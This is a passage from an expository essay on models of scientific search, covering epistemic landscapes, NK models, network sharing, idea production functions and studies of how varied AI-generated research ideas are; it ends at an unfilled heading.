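Even corrected followers waste much of their time on squares that someone has already explored. In *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, the philosopher Thoma (2015) argued that real scientists rarely do this. The economist John Hicks, for example, built on Keynes's *General Theory* rather than repeating it. Thoma also objected that researchers in the original model can see only one square away and move only one square at a time. If a step represents about two months' work, they know nothing about any project more than a few months away.

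In Thoma's version, nobody revisits a square if there is a new one within range. *Explorers* go to the unvisited square furthest from other people's work, and *extractors* go to the unvisited square closest to the best discovery someone else has made. She then varied how many squares both types could see and cross in one move.

Explorers did better without extractors when they could move only one square. After 50 rounds, 40 explorers had found 15% of the total significance on the map, while an equal mixture of the two types had found 8%. Mixed groups did best once the range reached three squares, and their advantage grew with the range, up to ten squares. Extractors with a short range rarely noticed a successful explorer, but those with a longer range could follow the best one. Mixed groups' results also varied less. At a range of ten, the share found after 150 rounds had a standard deviation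 of 12.5 percentage points for extractors alone, and 3.1 points when 40% of the group were explorers.

Researchers who could see the entire map made slower progress than those with a range of ten, apparently because the extractors all left the lower hill for the higher one as soon as someone found it. Seeing only part of the map kept researchers spread out.

Explorers are useful in this model, but Thoma found that at a range of ten, each extractor discovered more than four times as much as each explorer. She suggests that explorers may need prestige or special grants to compensate, much as priority rewards may be needed to attract people to unpopular problems. In her model, however, explorers never leave science, no matter how little they discover.

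*Science Utopia?* (2026) simulates ten years of academic life, with language models playing researchers who can drop out. Communities with many bold explorers covered more topics at first, but lost more of their members and ended up less diverse. Cautious explorers did more to keep a field broad in the long run. Language models may imitate how people write about academic careers rather than how academics behave, so this is weak evidence about real universities. But it shows that Thoma's best mixture could be hard to maintain if explorers must succeed to stay in research.

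### Rugged landscapes

The map with two smooth hills is easy to search because anyone who reaches a hill can walk to the top. In 1987, Simon Levin and Stuart Kauffman, the biologist behind the idea of the adjacent possible, developed a way to generate harder landscapes. An *NK landscape* has *N* yes-or-no choices. Each choice contributes an amount that depends on its own setting and the settings of *K* other choices, and the height of a combination is the average of the *N* amounts.

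Suppose a laboratory has a microscope, a camera and some software, and each can be old or new. There are three items, so *N* is 3, and if they don't interact, *K* is 0. Suppose also that an old item contributes 0.6 and a new one 0.9. Replacing one item raises the average contribution from 0.6 to 0.7, replacing a second raises it to 0.8, and replacing the third raises it to 0.9. The laboratory can reach the best combination by replacing one item at a time, in any order.

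Now suppose each item's contribution depends on whether it matches the next one, so *K* is now 1. The microscope feeds the camera, the camera feeds the software, and the software controls the microscope. An item contributes 0.6 if it and the next are both old, 0.9 if both are new, and 0.2 if they don't match.

| Equipment | Three contributions | Height |
|---|---|---|
| All old | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 |
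| One new | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Two new | 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.43 |
| All new | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 |

A laboratory with old equipment is now on a *local peak*, a combination that no single change can improve. Replacing one item takes it from 0.60 down to 0.33, so a researcher who accepts only improvements will never reach 0.90. (These contributions are chosen to keep the arithmetic short. In most NK models, the computer draws them at random.)

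More interaction creates more local peaks because each change affects more contributions. When *K* is 0, changing a choice affects only its own contribution, so a good change is good whatever else the researcher does, and there is a single peak. When every choice depends on all the others, any change replaces all *N* contributions with new random numbers. A combination's height then tells us nothing about the heights of its *N* neighbours. It is a local peak if it happens to be the highest of the *N* + 1, which has a probability of 1/(*N* + 1). The expected number of local peaks is therefore

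2ᴺ / (*N* + 1)

This gives two peaks for three choices, about 93 for ten and about 50,000 for twenty.

Alexander and colleagues tested social learning on landscapes like these. Whenever one simulated scientist found a change that helped, all the others copied it. When the contributions were random, copying made no real difference to how high they climbed. When similar combinations had similar heights, as on Weisberg and Muldoon's map, copying sped them up. With 96 choices that each depended on two others, the average number of steps fell from 994 to 508. Alexander and colleagues doubt that this kind of model can show whether scientists should learn from one another, because nobody knows the shape of a real research landscape.

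Their rule may understate how useful social learning is, because each scientist copies a single change and keeps everything else the same. In the equipment example, a laboratory that bought only the new software, because it had worked well in a laboratory where everything was new, would reduce its height from 0.60 to 0.33. A laboratory that copied the entire set-up would go straight to 0.90.

Advice can fail in the same way. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, gave simulated scientists an AI tool that made the same recommendations to everyone about some of their choices. The tool helped only if those choices were largely independent of their other choices and scientists used it in moderation. Otherwise the community converged too early and did worse in the long run. Having the tool pick at random from several good recommendations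 helped only under similar conditions. Recommendations that took account of each scientist's other choices helped under a much wider range of conditions.

### Can researchers share too much?

David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007) let simulated people copy whole solutions on an NK landscape. Each person adopted the best solution among their neighbours if it was better than their own, and otherwise tried changing their own. Well-connected groups improved faster at first, but groups with fewer connections found better solutions in the end. In a well-connected group, everyone soon copies the early leader and climbs the same local peak. With fewer connections, different parts of the group have time to climb different peaks before they hear about one another's solutions. Fazelpour and colleagues found the same pattern when they made copying more frequent.

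Kevin Zollman found a related effect in 2007 in a model with no landscape. The model's researchers compare an old treatment, known to work half the time, with a new one that is slightly better. In each round, they test whichever treatment they believe is better and share the results with their neighbours. Communities settled on the better treatment more often, but more slowly, when each researcher heard from only two others than when everyone heard from everyone.

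Bad luck can make a whole community give up on a new treatment that is better than the old one. Suppose the new treatment works 50.1% of the time. About 46% of trials with 1,000 patients will have fewer than 500 successes. If everyone hears about a few unlucky trials at once, they may all return to the old treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. In a sparse network, the bad news spreads slowly and someone is likely to keep testing.

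Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that this holds only for small communities, small trials and nearly equal treatments. If the new treatment works 55% of the time, fewer than one in a thousand trials of 1,000 patients will make it look worse than the old one. Sparse communication then slows everyone down and prevents almost no mistakes. It also matters most when a mistake does little harm, such as choosing a treatment that is 0.1 percentage points worse. For it to matter when the gap is large, the gap would have to be hard to detect for some other reason, such as a long delay before the benefits appear.

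The effect of a network also depends on how its members copy each other. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) describes a 2016 study by Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic in which a well-connected group did well if its members followed the majority instead of the most successful person. Several people have to adopt a new solution before it becomes the majority view, so the group keeps a variety of solutions for longer. Groups did worst when the network and the copying rule both encouraged exploration or both discouraged it.

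People may not follow any of these rules. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a landscape that should have favoured sparse networks, but the well-connected groups did better. The players adjusted how much they explored in response to what others did, which Lazer and Friedman's simulated people can't do.

Sharing helps most when researchers have different evidence. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated chemists choosing between the phlogiston and oxygen theories of combustion. Half could observe how much gas a burning substance took up, and the other half how its mass changed, the evidence that favoured oxygen. When the two groups shared only what each theory led them to expect, the gas group continued to favour phlogiston. When they also shared how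 strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

The mass group happened to have the better evidence, so passing on their confidence spread the correct theory, but in Zollman's model the same openness can spread a mistake. The simulation included both theories from the start, so it shows how chemists might come to accept Lavoisier's theory, but not how anyone would think of it.

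### Do diverse groups beat able ones?

Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004) claimed that a varied group of problem-solvers can beat a group of the best individuals. In their simulation, 2,000 positions around a circle have random heights. Each problem-solver has three step sizes between 1 and 12, checks the position each step would reach, and moves there if it is higher. When one gets stuck, the next takes over from the same position, and the group stops when nobody can find a higher one. Ten problem-solvers chosen at random did slightly better than the ten who had done best alone.

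The best individuals tended to have similar step sizes, so they got stuck in the same places. Ten people with three random step sizes each will have about 11 of the 12 sizes between them. A group with all 12 sizes gets stuck only at positions higher than all 12 others it can reach, or one position in 13. A group with only six sizes gets stuck at one in seven.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to the same effect, which others have cited in favour of diversity in companies and democracies. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem has almost no content, because its assumptions guarantee that somebody in the varied group can always find an improvement, while the "best" group consists in effect of copies of one person, who sometimes gets stuck. She also argued that the simulation shows the benefits of choosing at random, which mathematicians already knew about, and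 provides no evidence about diversity.

Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that the benefit comes from the variety of step sizes, and that random selection is just one way to get it. The arithmetic above supports him, since a group deliberately chosen to have all 12 step sizes would do just as well. But this justifies only the modest claim that adding people who get stuck in different places helps more than adding copies of the person you already have. It doesn't show that ability is unimportant.

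Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) found that Hong and Page's result also depends on the landscape being random. On a random landscape, a step size that works well in one place is no more likely than any other to work well elsewhere, so no one can gain expertise. On smoother landscapes, people who are good at one problem tend to be good at similar ones, and groups of the best individuals can outperform diverse groups. Real research fields presumably have enough structure for experience to help.

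### What a small map leaves out

Weisberg and Muldoon's map has 10,201 squares, so a hundred researchers could cover it by visiting about 102 squares each. The share of the map explored is therefore a sensible measure of progress. In a space as large as the 50-component one described earlier, that share would always be close to zero, and progress would depend on whether researchers look in the right places.

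The size of the map also affects how much researchers gain by avoiding one another. Researchers who wander at random will often cross paths on a small map, but would almost never meet in a space with dozens of dimensions. A rule like the mavericks' would make little difference there unless something drew researchers to the same few places, such as a shared education or a famous result. Weisberg and Muldoon scatter their researchers at random, which removes one of the main reasons real researchers have the same ideas.

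In two dimensions, a line of visited squares can also block a searcher's way. To check whether this was why her short-range extractors did badly, Thoma let them jump over other people's paths. Mixed groups still had no clear advantage, so blocking doesn't seem to explain her results. The problem arises only on a flat map, because a path can't enclose anything in a space with more dimensions.

Weisberg and Muldoon acknowledge other simplifications. In their model, research costs nothing, every approach takes the same time, and each visit reveals the approach's exact significance. The landscape also never changes, whereas a real discovery often makes new approaches possible and old ones pointless. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) objects more broadly that designers can give these landscapes almost any shape they like, so it is hard to know which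 results apply to real science. *An Agent-based Model of Citation Behavior* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by replacing the invented grid with the citation network of a real field, the biology of the tiny packages that cells release.

Claims that one kind of scientist or network is best have generally not held up when the models' assumptions changed. Mavericks lost their advantage when Alexander and colleagues corrected the program, sparse networks lose theirs when the better option is easy to recognise, and varied groups can lose theirs on smoother landscapes. A finding that has held up better is that quickly copying the leader brings early progress but reduces later progress when a problem has many local peaks, and does little harm when it has few. March, Lazer and Friedman, and Fazelpour and colleagues all found some version of this trade-off, although their models have different rules.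 Mason and Watts's experiments suggest that real people may avoid the later loss by exploring more when they see others copying.

### How real researchers search

A programming contest tested part of this claim. Wu, Li and Evans (2018), in *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction*, describe a field experiment by Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani in which 733 programmers competed to write software for comparing and labelling genetic sequences. Some could see and reuse one another's intermediate solutions, and others worked in secret. The first group concentrated on the most successful early approaches, while the second tried a much wider range. The first group still got better results. Wu and colleagues suggest that this was because the problem was fairly simple, and that secrecy might work better on a complex one, which the experiment didn't include.

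Close contact may also make published results less reliable. Evans and two colleagues checked 51,292 published claims about how drugs affect genes against the results of a large automated experiment. Claims were much less likely to match those results if they came from communities in which a few scientists had collaborated on many of the papers. These scientists tended to read the same literature and use the same methods, so their papers confirmed one another without being independent tests.

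Andrey Rzhetsky, Jacob Foster, Ian Foster and James Evans (2015) made the most direct comparison between how scientists search and how they could search. They treated biomedical knowledge as a network in which chemicals are points and a published relationship between two chemicals is a link. In this model, a chemical's importance is its number of existing links, and the difficulty of connecting two chemicals depends on how many links apart they are. From millions of papers and patents published over 30 years, they estimated how strongly researchers prefer important chemicals and short distances between them. They then simulated thousands of alternative strategies on a sample of the network.

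Researchers mostly added links around chemicals that were already well known, and they became more conservative over time. Wu and colleagues explain that this strategy works well in a young field, because a popular chemical is more likely than an obscure one to be useful in a new context. It becomes wasteful in a mature field, where researchers have already tried most of the promising combinations. Many of those attempts failed and nobody published them, so later researchers repeat them.

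Suppose a field has ten popular chemicals, which form 45 pairs, and a fifth of those pairs have a relationship worth publishing. Another 1,000 obscure chemicals form about half a million pairs, of which 2% are worth publishing. The first researchers should test the popular pairs, which are ten times as likely to succeed. Once they have tested all 45, the journals will contain only the nine successes. The other 36 pairs will look untried to a newcomer and still involve the field's most important chemicals, but all of them will fail. The newcomer would do better to test obscure pairs, even at a 2% success rate.

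Rzhetsky and colleagues found that some of the alternative strategies were much more efficient at exploring a mature network, and that taking more risks and publishing failures would substantially speed up discovery. Their simulations measure how quickly researchers find links, not how valuable the links are. If links between important chemicals are more useful to doctors, the existing strategy is less wasteful than it looks. It also suits scientists who need to publish regularly, which they couldn't do if they had 49 failures for each success.

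## How much faster does discovery go with more researchers?

A field with ten times as many researchers would probably make discoveries faster, but not ten times faster. Some of the newcomers would repeat one another's work, and others would have to wait for equipment or for somebody else's result. Economists describe the relationship with an *idea production function*. Charles Jones, whose model of recipes came up earlier, introduced the usual form in 1995:

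d*A*/d*t* = θ *S*^λ *A*^φ

*A* is the stock of knowledge, and d*A*/d*t* is the amount researchers add to it each year. *S* is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant for their general effectiveness. The *parallelism exponent*, λ, is the percentage by which research output rises when the number of researchers working at the same time rises by one per cent. The other exponent, φ, describes how past discoveries affect new ones. Nobody can count the ideas in an economy, so economists usually measure *A* by *productivity*, the amount the economy produces from given quantities of labour and capital.

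If λ is 1, ten times as many researchers add ten times as much knowledge a year. If λ is 0.75, they add 5.6 times as much, and if it is 0.5, 3.2 times as much. Jones and Williams (1997), in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, call this loss the *stepping on toes* effect. Individual researchers don't notice it, because each is too small a part of the total to affect anyone else's chances much.

A positive φ means that past discoveries make new ones easier, for example by providing a new instrument. Jones and Williams call this *standing on shoulders*. A negative φ means that new discoveries get harder because earlier researchers have already found the easiest ideas. Karnofsky, in *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, compares innovation to mining, and guesses that a modern-day Shakespeare would at best have a career like the screenwriter Aaron Sorkin's.

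With a constant number of researchers, the time they need to raise *A* from *A*₁ to *A*₂ is

(*A*₂^(1−φ) − *A*₁^(1−φ)) / ((1 − φ) θ *S*^λ)

The number of researchers appears only in *S*^λ. So if λ is 0.75, ten times as many researchers will reach any given level of knowledge 5.6 times as fast, whatever φ is. But φ affects how much more they learn in a fixed time. Suppose a field would normally double its knowledge in twenty years. With ten times the researchers, it would multiply its knowledge by 6.6 in that time if φ were 0, but only by 3.4 if φ were −2.

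### Crowding or harder ideas?

American research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity growth has slowed somewhat. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) calculate that growth per unit of research effort has fallen by a factor of 41. They assume λ is 1, so they attribute none of this fall to crowding. If λ were 0.75, the 23-fold increase in effort would be equivalent to only a 10.5-fold increase without crowding, and growth would have become about 19 times harder instead of 41. If λ were 0.5, growth would have become about 8.5 times harder.

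Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 partly because a lower value changes the size of the decline but doesn't remove it. They checked their main results with a λ of 3/4. They saw no consensus on the right value. One economist has considered a λ above 1, which could occur if researchers help one another. Another has shown that patent races and duplication are possible even when λ is 1.

The historical data can't settle the matter, because research effort and productivity have both grown fairly steadily. When they do, the production function requires only that

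λ × (growth rate of *S*) = (1 − φ) × (growth rate of *A*)

In the United States, research effort grew by an average of 5.15% a year from 1948 to 2014 and productivity by 1.41%, according to *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). These rates are consistent with a λ of 1 and a φ of about −2.7, a λ of 0.5 and a φ of −0.8, or a λ of 0.2 and a φ of 0.3. In the last case, past discoveries make new ones easier to find rather than harder.

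Small departures from steady growth could in principle let us estimate the two exponents separately, but the American data contain too few of them. The correlation between research effort and productivity is 0.974, so Erdil and colleagues estimate that 67 years of data are only about as informative as three independent observations. Their best estimate of λ is 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.85. The 95% interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 3, so they can't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that measured research effort had no effect on productivity.

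They had better data for Stockfish, a chess program that contributors have improved continually since 2013. They measured progress by how much less computing power the program needed to play equally well, and effort by the number of tests that contributors completed each day. Progress and effort were much less closely correlated, and they estimated λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. At that value, ten times as many tests would produce about 2.5 times as much progress. But ten times as many tests of the same few people's ideas may well achieve less than ten times as many researchers would. Contributors may also run more tests when progress looks likely, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

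Erdil and colleagues had only one measurement of progress for each of four other kinds of software, including computer vision. They combined each measurement with a broad initial guess, and the resulting 90% intervals ran from below 0.4 to above 5.

Other published estimates tend to be much lower. Sequeira and Neves (2020) pooled them in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* and found an average of about 0.2, which means that ten times the resources would produce only 1.6 times as much. They also found some evidence of publication bias. The earlier estimates listed in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) range from 0.10 to 0.85. Several of the lowest come from equations for patents, and patents depend on the law and company policy as well as on discoveries.

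The average of 0.2 may be too low. Sequeira and Neves report higher values from studies that use instrumental variables, a method that isolates changes in research effort that have an outside cause. This method can also correct for random errors in measuring effort, which usually pull an estimate towards zero.

A low λ doesn't by itself mean that society has too many researchers. Jones and Williams reviewed studies of company research that put the return on additional spending at about 28% a year or more. Those estimates already account for any losses from duplicated work. Jones and Williams showed that when λ is below 1, the true return to society is higher than such estimates by (1 − λ) times the economy's growth rate. They concluded that the best level of spending was about four times the actual level. The published version, Jones and Williams (1998), puts it at two to four times or more.

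### What duplication alone would do

None of these papers derives λ from measured duplication rates, so the following calculation is new. It uses the Poisson model from earlier, in which each idea has an average of μ finders and researchers find a share 1 − *e*^(−μ) of all ideas. If 1% more researchers raise μ by 1%, the percentage increase in the number of ideas found is

λ = μ / (*e*^μ − 1)

In the same model, this expression is also the share of found ideas that are singletons, and the rest are multiples. So if duplication were the only thing that reduced λ, λ would equal the singleton share. If a field lost one researcher in a hundred at random, it would lose about 1% of its singletons but almost none of its multiples, because somebody else found those too. This reasoning works even if some ideas are easier to find than others.

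A duplication rate of 3% therefore implies a λ of 0.97. Duplication could explain the other values only if it were far more common than anyone has measured.

| λ | Where the value comes from | Output with ten times the input | Share of finds that would have to be multiples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | A 3% duplication rate | 9.3 times | 3% |
| 0.75 | Bloom and colleagues' check | 5.6 times | 25% |
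| 0.39 | Erdil and colleagues' estimate for Stockfish | 2.5 times | 61% |
| 0.2 | Sequeira and Neves's average | 1.6 times | 80% |

The third column assumes that λ stays the same as the field grows, but duplication would make it fall. If all ideas were equally easy to find, a field with a 3% duplication rate that hired ten times as many researchers would find only 7.7 times as many ideas, and λ would drop to about 0.73. If the field started with the same duplication rate but had 100 easy ideas and an almost endless stock of obscure ones, as in an earlier example, it would find 9.4 times as many.

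Measured rates also miss researchers who were scooped early. The earlier calculation for proteins put the risk of losing a race at about 14% over a whole project, which would imply a λ of about 0.85 in the Poisson model. This probably exaggerates the loss, since a team beaten halfway through can spend the rest of its time on something else.

Counting every idea equally overstates λ if researchers duplicate important ideas more often. If we weight ideas by their value, λ becomes the share of total value that comes from singletons. Suppose 3% of discoveries are multiples and each is worth ten times as much as a singleton. Multiples then account for 24% of the value, and λ falls from 0.97 to 0.76. But in Hill and Stein's protein data, projects in a race received only about one and a half times as many citations as the others. At that ratio, λ would be about 0.96. Citations may understate how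 much more the best discoveries are worth, but duplication alone would not bring λ down to 0.75 in a field like structural biology.

### Other reasons why more people help less

Some research steps have to happen in order. If adding people can't speed up a fifth of a project, and the rest divides perfectly among them, ten times as many researchers will finish it only 3.6 times as fast. No number of researchers could finish it more than five times as fast.

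Larger groups also spend more time coordinating. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a hundred people form 4,950. A field can avoid much of this by splitting into independent teams, but those teams are more likely to duplicate one another's work without knowing it.

Equipment may also run short. Ten times as many astronomers sharing the same telescopes will mostly wait longer to use them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this limit separately for AI research by combining labour and computing power into one measure of effort before applying λ. In that model, doubling both doubles the effort, but doubling only the researchers may add little if more thought can't replace computing power. If a study counts only researchers, its estimate of λ will include the effect of this shortage.

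The same problem arises with talent, because if a field hires its best candidates first, later recruits will achieve less even if they never duplicate anyone's work. Bloom and colleagues try to correct for this by dividing research spending by the average earnings of highly educated workers. A less able researcher presumably earns less and so counts for less. Their λ should therefore be higher than one based on headcount. They acknowledge that the correction is imperfect, partly because the average graduate may be less able now that more people attend college.

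The effect of adding researchers also depends on how quickly they are added. Bloom and colleagues expect more duplication and a greater shortage of talent if a country doubles its research within a year than if it does so gradually. Gradual growth gives people time to train, build equipment and open new areas. Estimates based on decades of slow growth may therefore be too optimistic about a sudden increase, but forecasts for automated research tend to use such estimates. For example, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses Bloom and colleagues' figure for how quickly ideas get harder to find, which was calculated by assuming that λ is 1.

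It also mentions an alternative formula in which growth rises with the logarithm of research effort. Under that formula, going from a thousand researchers to ten thousand would increase growth by a third, but going from a million to ten million would increase it by only a sixth, so no single value of λ could describe both.

### Do researchers "stack"?

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, says that researchers *stack* if four times as many highly skilled people can finish a job in about a quarter of the time, which would mean a λ of about 1. He thinks they don't stack in *alignment*, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because each able newcomer starts a new line of research instead of speeding up an existing one. In his view, Yudkowsky's and Christiano's programmes don't help each other, and adding Wentworth speeds up neither. He says support staff and a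 few like-minded colleagues might double a leading researcher's speed, but adding more people would help little.

Soares's explanation is nearly the opposite of duplication. He thinks the space of ideas is so broad, and people's intuitions so thinly scattered over it, that able researchers seldom have the same idea. If he is right, almost every idea they found would be a singleton, and the calculation above would give a λ close to 1. Ten times as many people could produce ten times as many ideas and still take just as long to find a solution, because ten unfinished approaches don't combine into a finished one.

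One reply was that most directions lead nowhere, and nobody can tell which until someone has tried them, so extra researchers reduce the risk of failure, much as Merton argued. This is a good reason to hire more people, but it doesn't contradict Soares's claim about time, because if every direction takes 30 years, even a thousand researchers won't find a solution sooner.

Soares used the 30-year case as a deliberately crude example, and he accepts that paths differ in length. How much this speeds up discovery depends on how unpredictable the lengths are. Suppose every path eventually works, each takes 30 years on average, and the field needs only the quickest.

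| Time that one direction takes | Wait with one researcher | With four | With ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30 years | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| Anywhere from 10 to 50 years, all equally likely | 30 years | 18 years | 13.6 years |
| Equally likely to succeed in any year | 30 years | 7.5 years | 3 years |

Adding researchers speeds up discovery in proportion to their number if success depends on a lucky insight that could come at any time, but hardly at all if it requires decades of patient development. Another commenter supported Soares, suggesting that demanding new fields usually take 30 to 40 years to mature because the first generation of students mostly follows the founders. He couldn't think of any field that had matured faster. But historians would have to compare fields of different sizes to show that more people wouldn't have helped.

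Another reply compared leading researchers to computer programs that explore a space from several starting points, as in Markov chain Monte Carlo. Adding programs helps until there are so many that each spends most of its time reaching a useful part of the space. The commenter suggested that a sign of an overcrowded field is even very productive people routinely finding that others have already examined their ideas. He guessed that alignment was nowhere near that point.

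Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another AI safety researcher, has a different reason to doubt that adding researchers helps. He was responding to an argument that artificial general intelligence, AI that can work things out as broadly as people can, may arrive soon because the resources going into AI are growing so fast. He argued that original thinking about intelligence has grown much less than computing power, that many new AI researchers think along similar lines, and that many scale up, apply or vary existing ideas. He also thought that extra people could barely speed up discoveries that have to come one after another.

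Correlation of this kind can slow discovery even if nobody publishes the same result twice. If ten researchers try ten independent directions that each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If shared training leads them to only three different directions, that chance falls to 27%. Soares and Benson-Tilsen could both be right if a few leading researchers explore very different directions while most newcomers follow the same fashions. Neither offers measurements, and a count of published multiples would miss most of the correlation that worries Benson-Tilsen, because ten variations on one failing approach can all look like different ideas.

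## Do AI research systems repeat one another's ideas?

Anyone can give an AI system the same task thousands of times and count how often it repeats an idea, which would be impossible with a human researcher. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a language model produce 4,000 ideas on each of several topics in language processing, and only about 200 per topic were distinct. Expert reviewers still rated the model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, so ideas can look original individually even when the collection is repetitive.

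If all the model's ideas were equally likely, a sample of 311 would contain about 158 distinct ones. Kornish and Ulrich's students produced 271 distinct ideas in a sample of the same size. The comparison is rough because human raters matched the students' ideas, while Si and colleagues used a computed similarity score. The model also dates from 2024. Later studies have tested newer models and more elaborate systems, but most measure how similar the ideas are rather than how many are the same.

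### Ideas from twelve fields

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) compared AI-generated ideas with human research. They grouped papers from 12 fields by the earlier work they cited, which gave 155 research areas, such as pancreatic cancer treatment and offshore wind power. In each run, an AI system received the titles and abstracts of five related papers and had to propose a new research idea.

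They used five *frameworks*, programs that tell a language model what to do at each step. The simplest had the model produce an idea in one step. AI Scientist had it criticise and revise its idea over five rounds, ResearchAgent worked out the problem, then the method, then the experiment, and Agent Laboratory simulated a discussion between a postdoc and a PhD student. Co-Scientist generated competing hypotheses and ranked them in a tournament. All but the simplest could search for more papers. All five included instructions to be novel, and in Agent Laboratory the idea had to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Together the systems produced 219,655 usable ideas.

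| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth: average distance between ideas in the same research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords that the ideas cover | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score, based on similar human papers for the AI ideas | 0.387 | 0.492 |

AI ideas stayed closer to the starting papers than human papers did in all twelve fields, and they were less spread out in every field except mathematics. There they were slightly more spread out, but the difference was not statistically significant. The systems mostly kept the question and changed the method. Of their ideas, 90.4% used a method that was absent from the starting papers, but only 10.5% asked a question that was absent from them.

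Part of the gap probably comes from the task. An idea that has to build on five papers will tend to lie between them, so a collection of such ideas will be less spread out than the five papers, even if no two ideas are alike. The human papers in the second row only had to cite one of the five. Researchers often cite a paper just to borrow a technique, so some of those human papers probably weren't meant to continue the same line of work.

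The exact sizes of the gaps are also doubtful, though the direction of the results is more reliable. The breadth gaps for the twelve fields average about 0.03, not 0.045. Each framework's citation score is above 0.41, so no average of those scores could produce the overall 0.387.

Four of the five models were small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, accounted for only 2,400 of the 232,800 runs, all with starting papers from 2022. Its ideas were the only ones that resembled papers as highly cited as the human follow-up work. But they were also the least varied of any model's, with a breadth of 0.518, compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers. One small sample can't show that stronger models have less varied ideas, but it gives no sign that using a stronger model is enough to make the ideas more varied.

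### Similar is not the same

The distances in the table are calculated from *embeddings*, long lists of numbers that a model produces from texts. We can picture each list as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, where texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The *cosine distance* between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so it is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. To limit the effect of writing style, Tang and Yang had a language model extract the question and method from every idea and paper, and embedded only those.

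Breadth is the average of this distance over all pairs of ideas in a research area. It is a poor measure of duplication, because most pairs of ideas don't match even in a very repetitive collection. Suppose a system produces 1,000 ideas that are really 100 ideas repeated ten times each. Nine-tenths of its output is redundant, but only 4,500 of the 499,500 pairs are identical. If the ideas in the other pairs were as far apart as human papers are on average, breadth would be 0.594, less than 1% below the human figure of 0.599.

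Breadth can also fall without any duplication. If every pair of ideas were 7.5% closer together than pairs of human papers, breadth would be 0.554 even if no two ideas were the same. Identical pairs could instead account for the whole gap if about 7.5% of pairs matched, which would make the effective number of ideas only about 13 in each research area. Because the same breadth is compatible with no repetition or a great deal of it, counting duplicates would require someone to judge whether particular ideas match, as Kornish and Ulrich's raters did.

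One of Tang and Yang's examples shows how hard that judgement can be. The starting papers were about how graph neural networks, which learn from data about linked points, can pass information between points that are far apart. All five frameworks, running the same model, proposed ways to do this. Four of the five proposals used or modified random walks (paths that hop from point to point), and four used polynomials. No two were quite the same, and a reviewer might call them five methods or five versions of one.

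### Joining things together

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared the kinds of ideas that researchers and language models produce. For each of 11,683 published papers from three machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. They gave nine language models the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and asked for a new idea. Another model then sorted the human and AI ideas by the research gap they addressed and the method they used, with seven categories for each.

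Among the human ideas, 12.1% tried to connect separate literatures, methods or bodies of evidence, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas. Only 5.1% of the human ideas relied mainly on combining or unifying existing approaches, compared with 22.5% to 38.7% of the models'. Human researchers were much more likely than the models to replace one faulty part of a method or to separate two things that others had confused. *Replace* was the main verb in 9.1% of one-sentence summaries of the human ideas, but in only 0.9% of summaries of ideas from the two models examined more closely.

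These figures are shares of broad types of idea, so they show crowding more directly than duplication. Two randomly chosen human ideas would both be about connecting things 1.5% of the time, compared with 22% to 41% for two ideas from the same model. But two ideas of this type can still be different, since one might connect genetics with climate records while the other connects two ways of training a robot.

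Chen, Zhao and Cohan also compared embeddings of the ideas that two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, proposed when given the same papers. Different companies had trained the models separately, but their ideas had an average similarity of 0.83 to each other, compared with 0.72 and 0.78 to the idea of a person who had worked from those papers. The comparison doesn't show how often two people would have come closer to each other, because there was only one human idea for each set of papers.

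The task itself may have encouraged the models to connect papers, since it gave them half a dozen abstracts and asked for a gap across them. The human researchers chose their own reading, could try things out, and were in the sample only because their ideas had worked well enough to publish. However, changing the wording of the prompt made little difference to the models' preference for connecting things. Giving two of the models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts also made little difference, and left their ideas slightly less like the human distribution.

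Letting models reason at length before answering did not make their ideas more varied either. In tests by Chen, Zhao and Cohan, it raised the share of ideas about connecting things from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Among the models, proposals from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the stronger ones tested, gave the most varied reasons for doing research, but these were still much less varied than the reasons in human papers. Claude's proposals were rated slightly more specific and less formulaic than the human ones, so a narrow range of ideas does not necessarily make the work look poor.

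### Groups of simulated researchers

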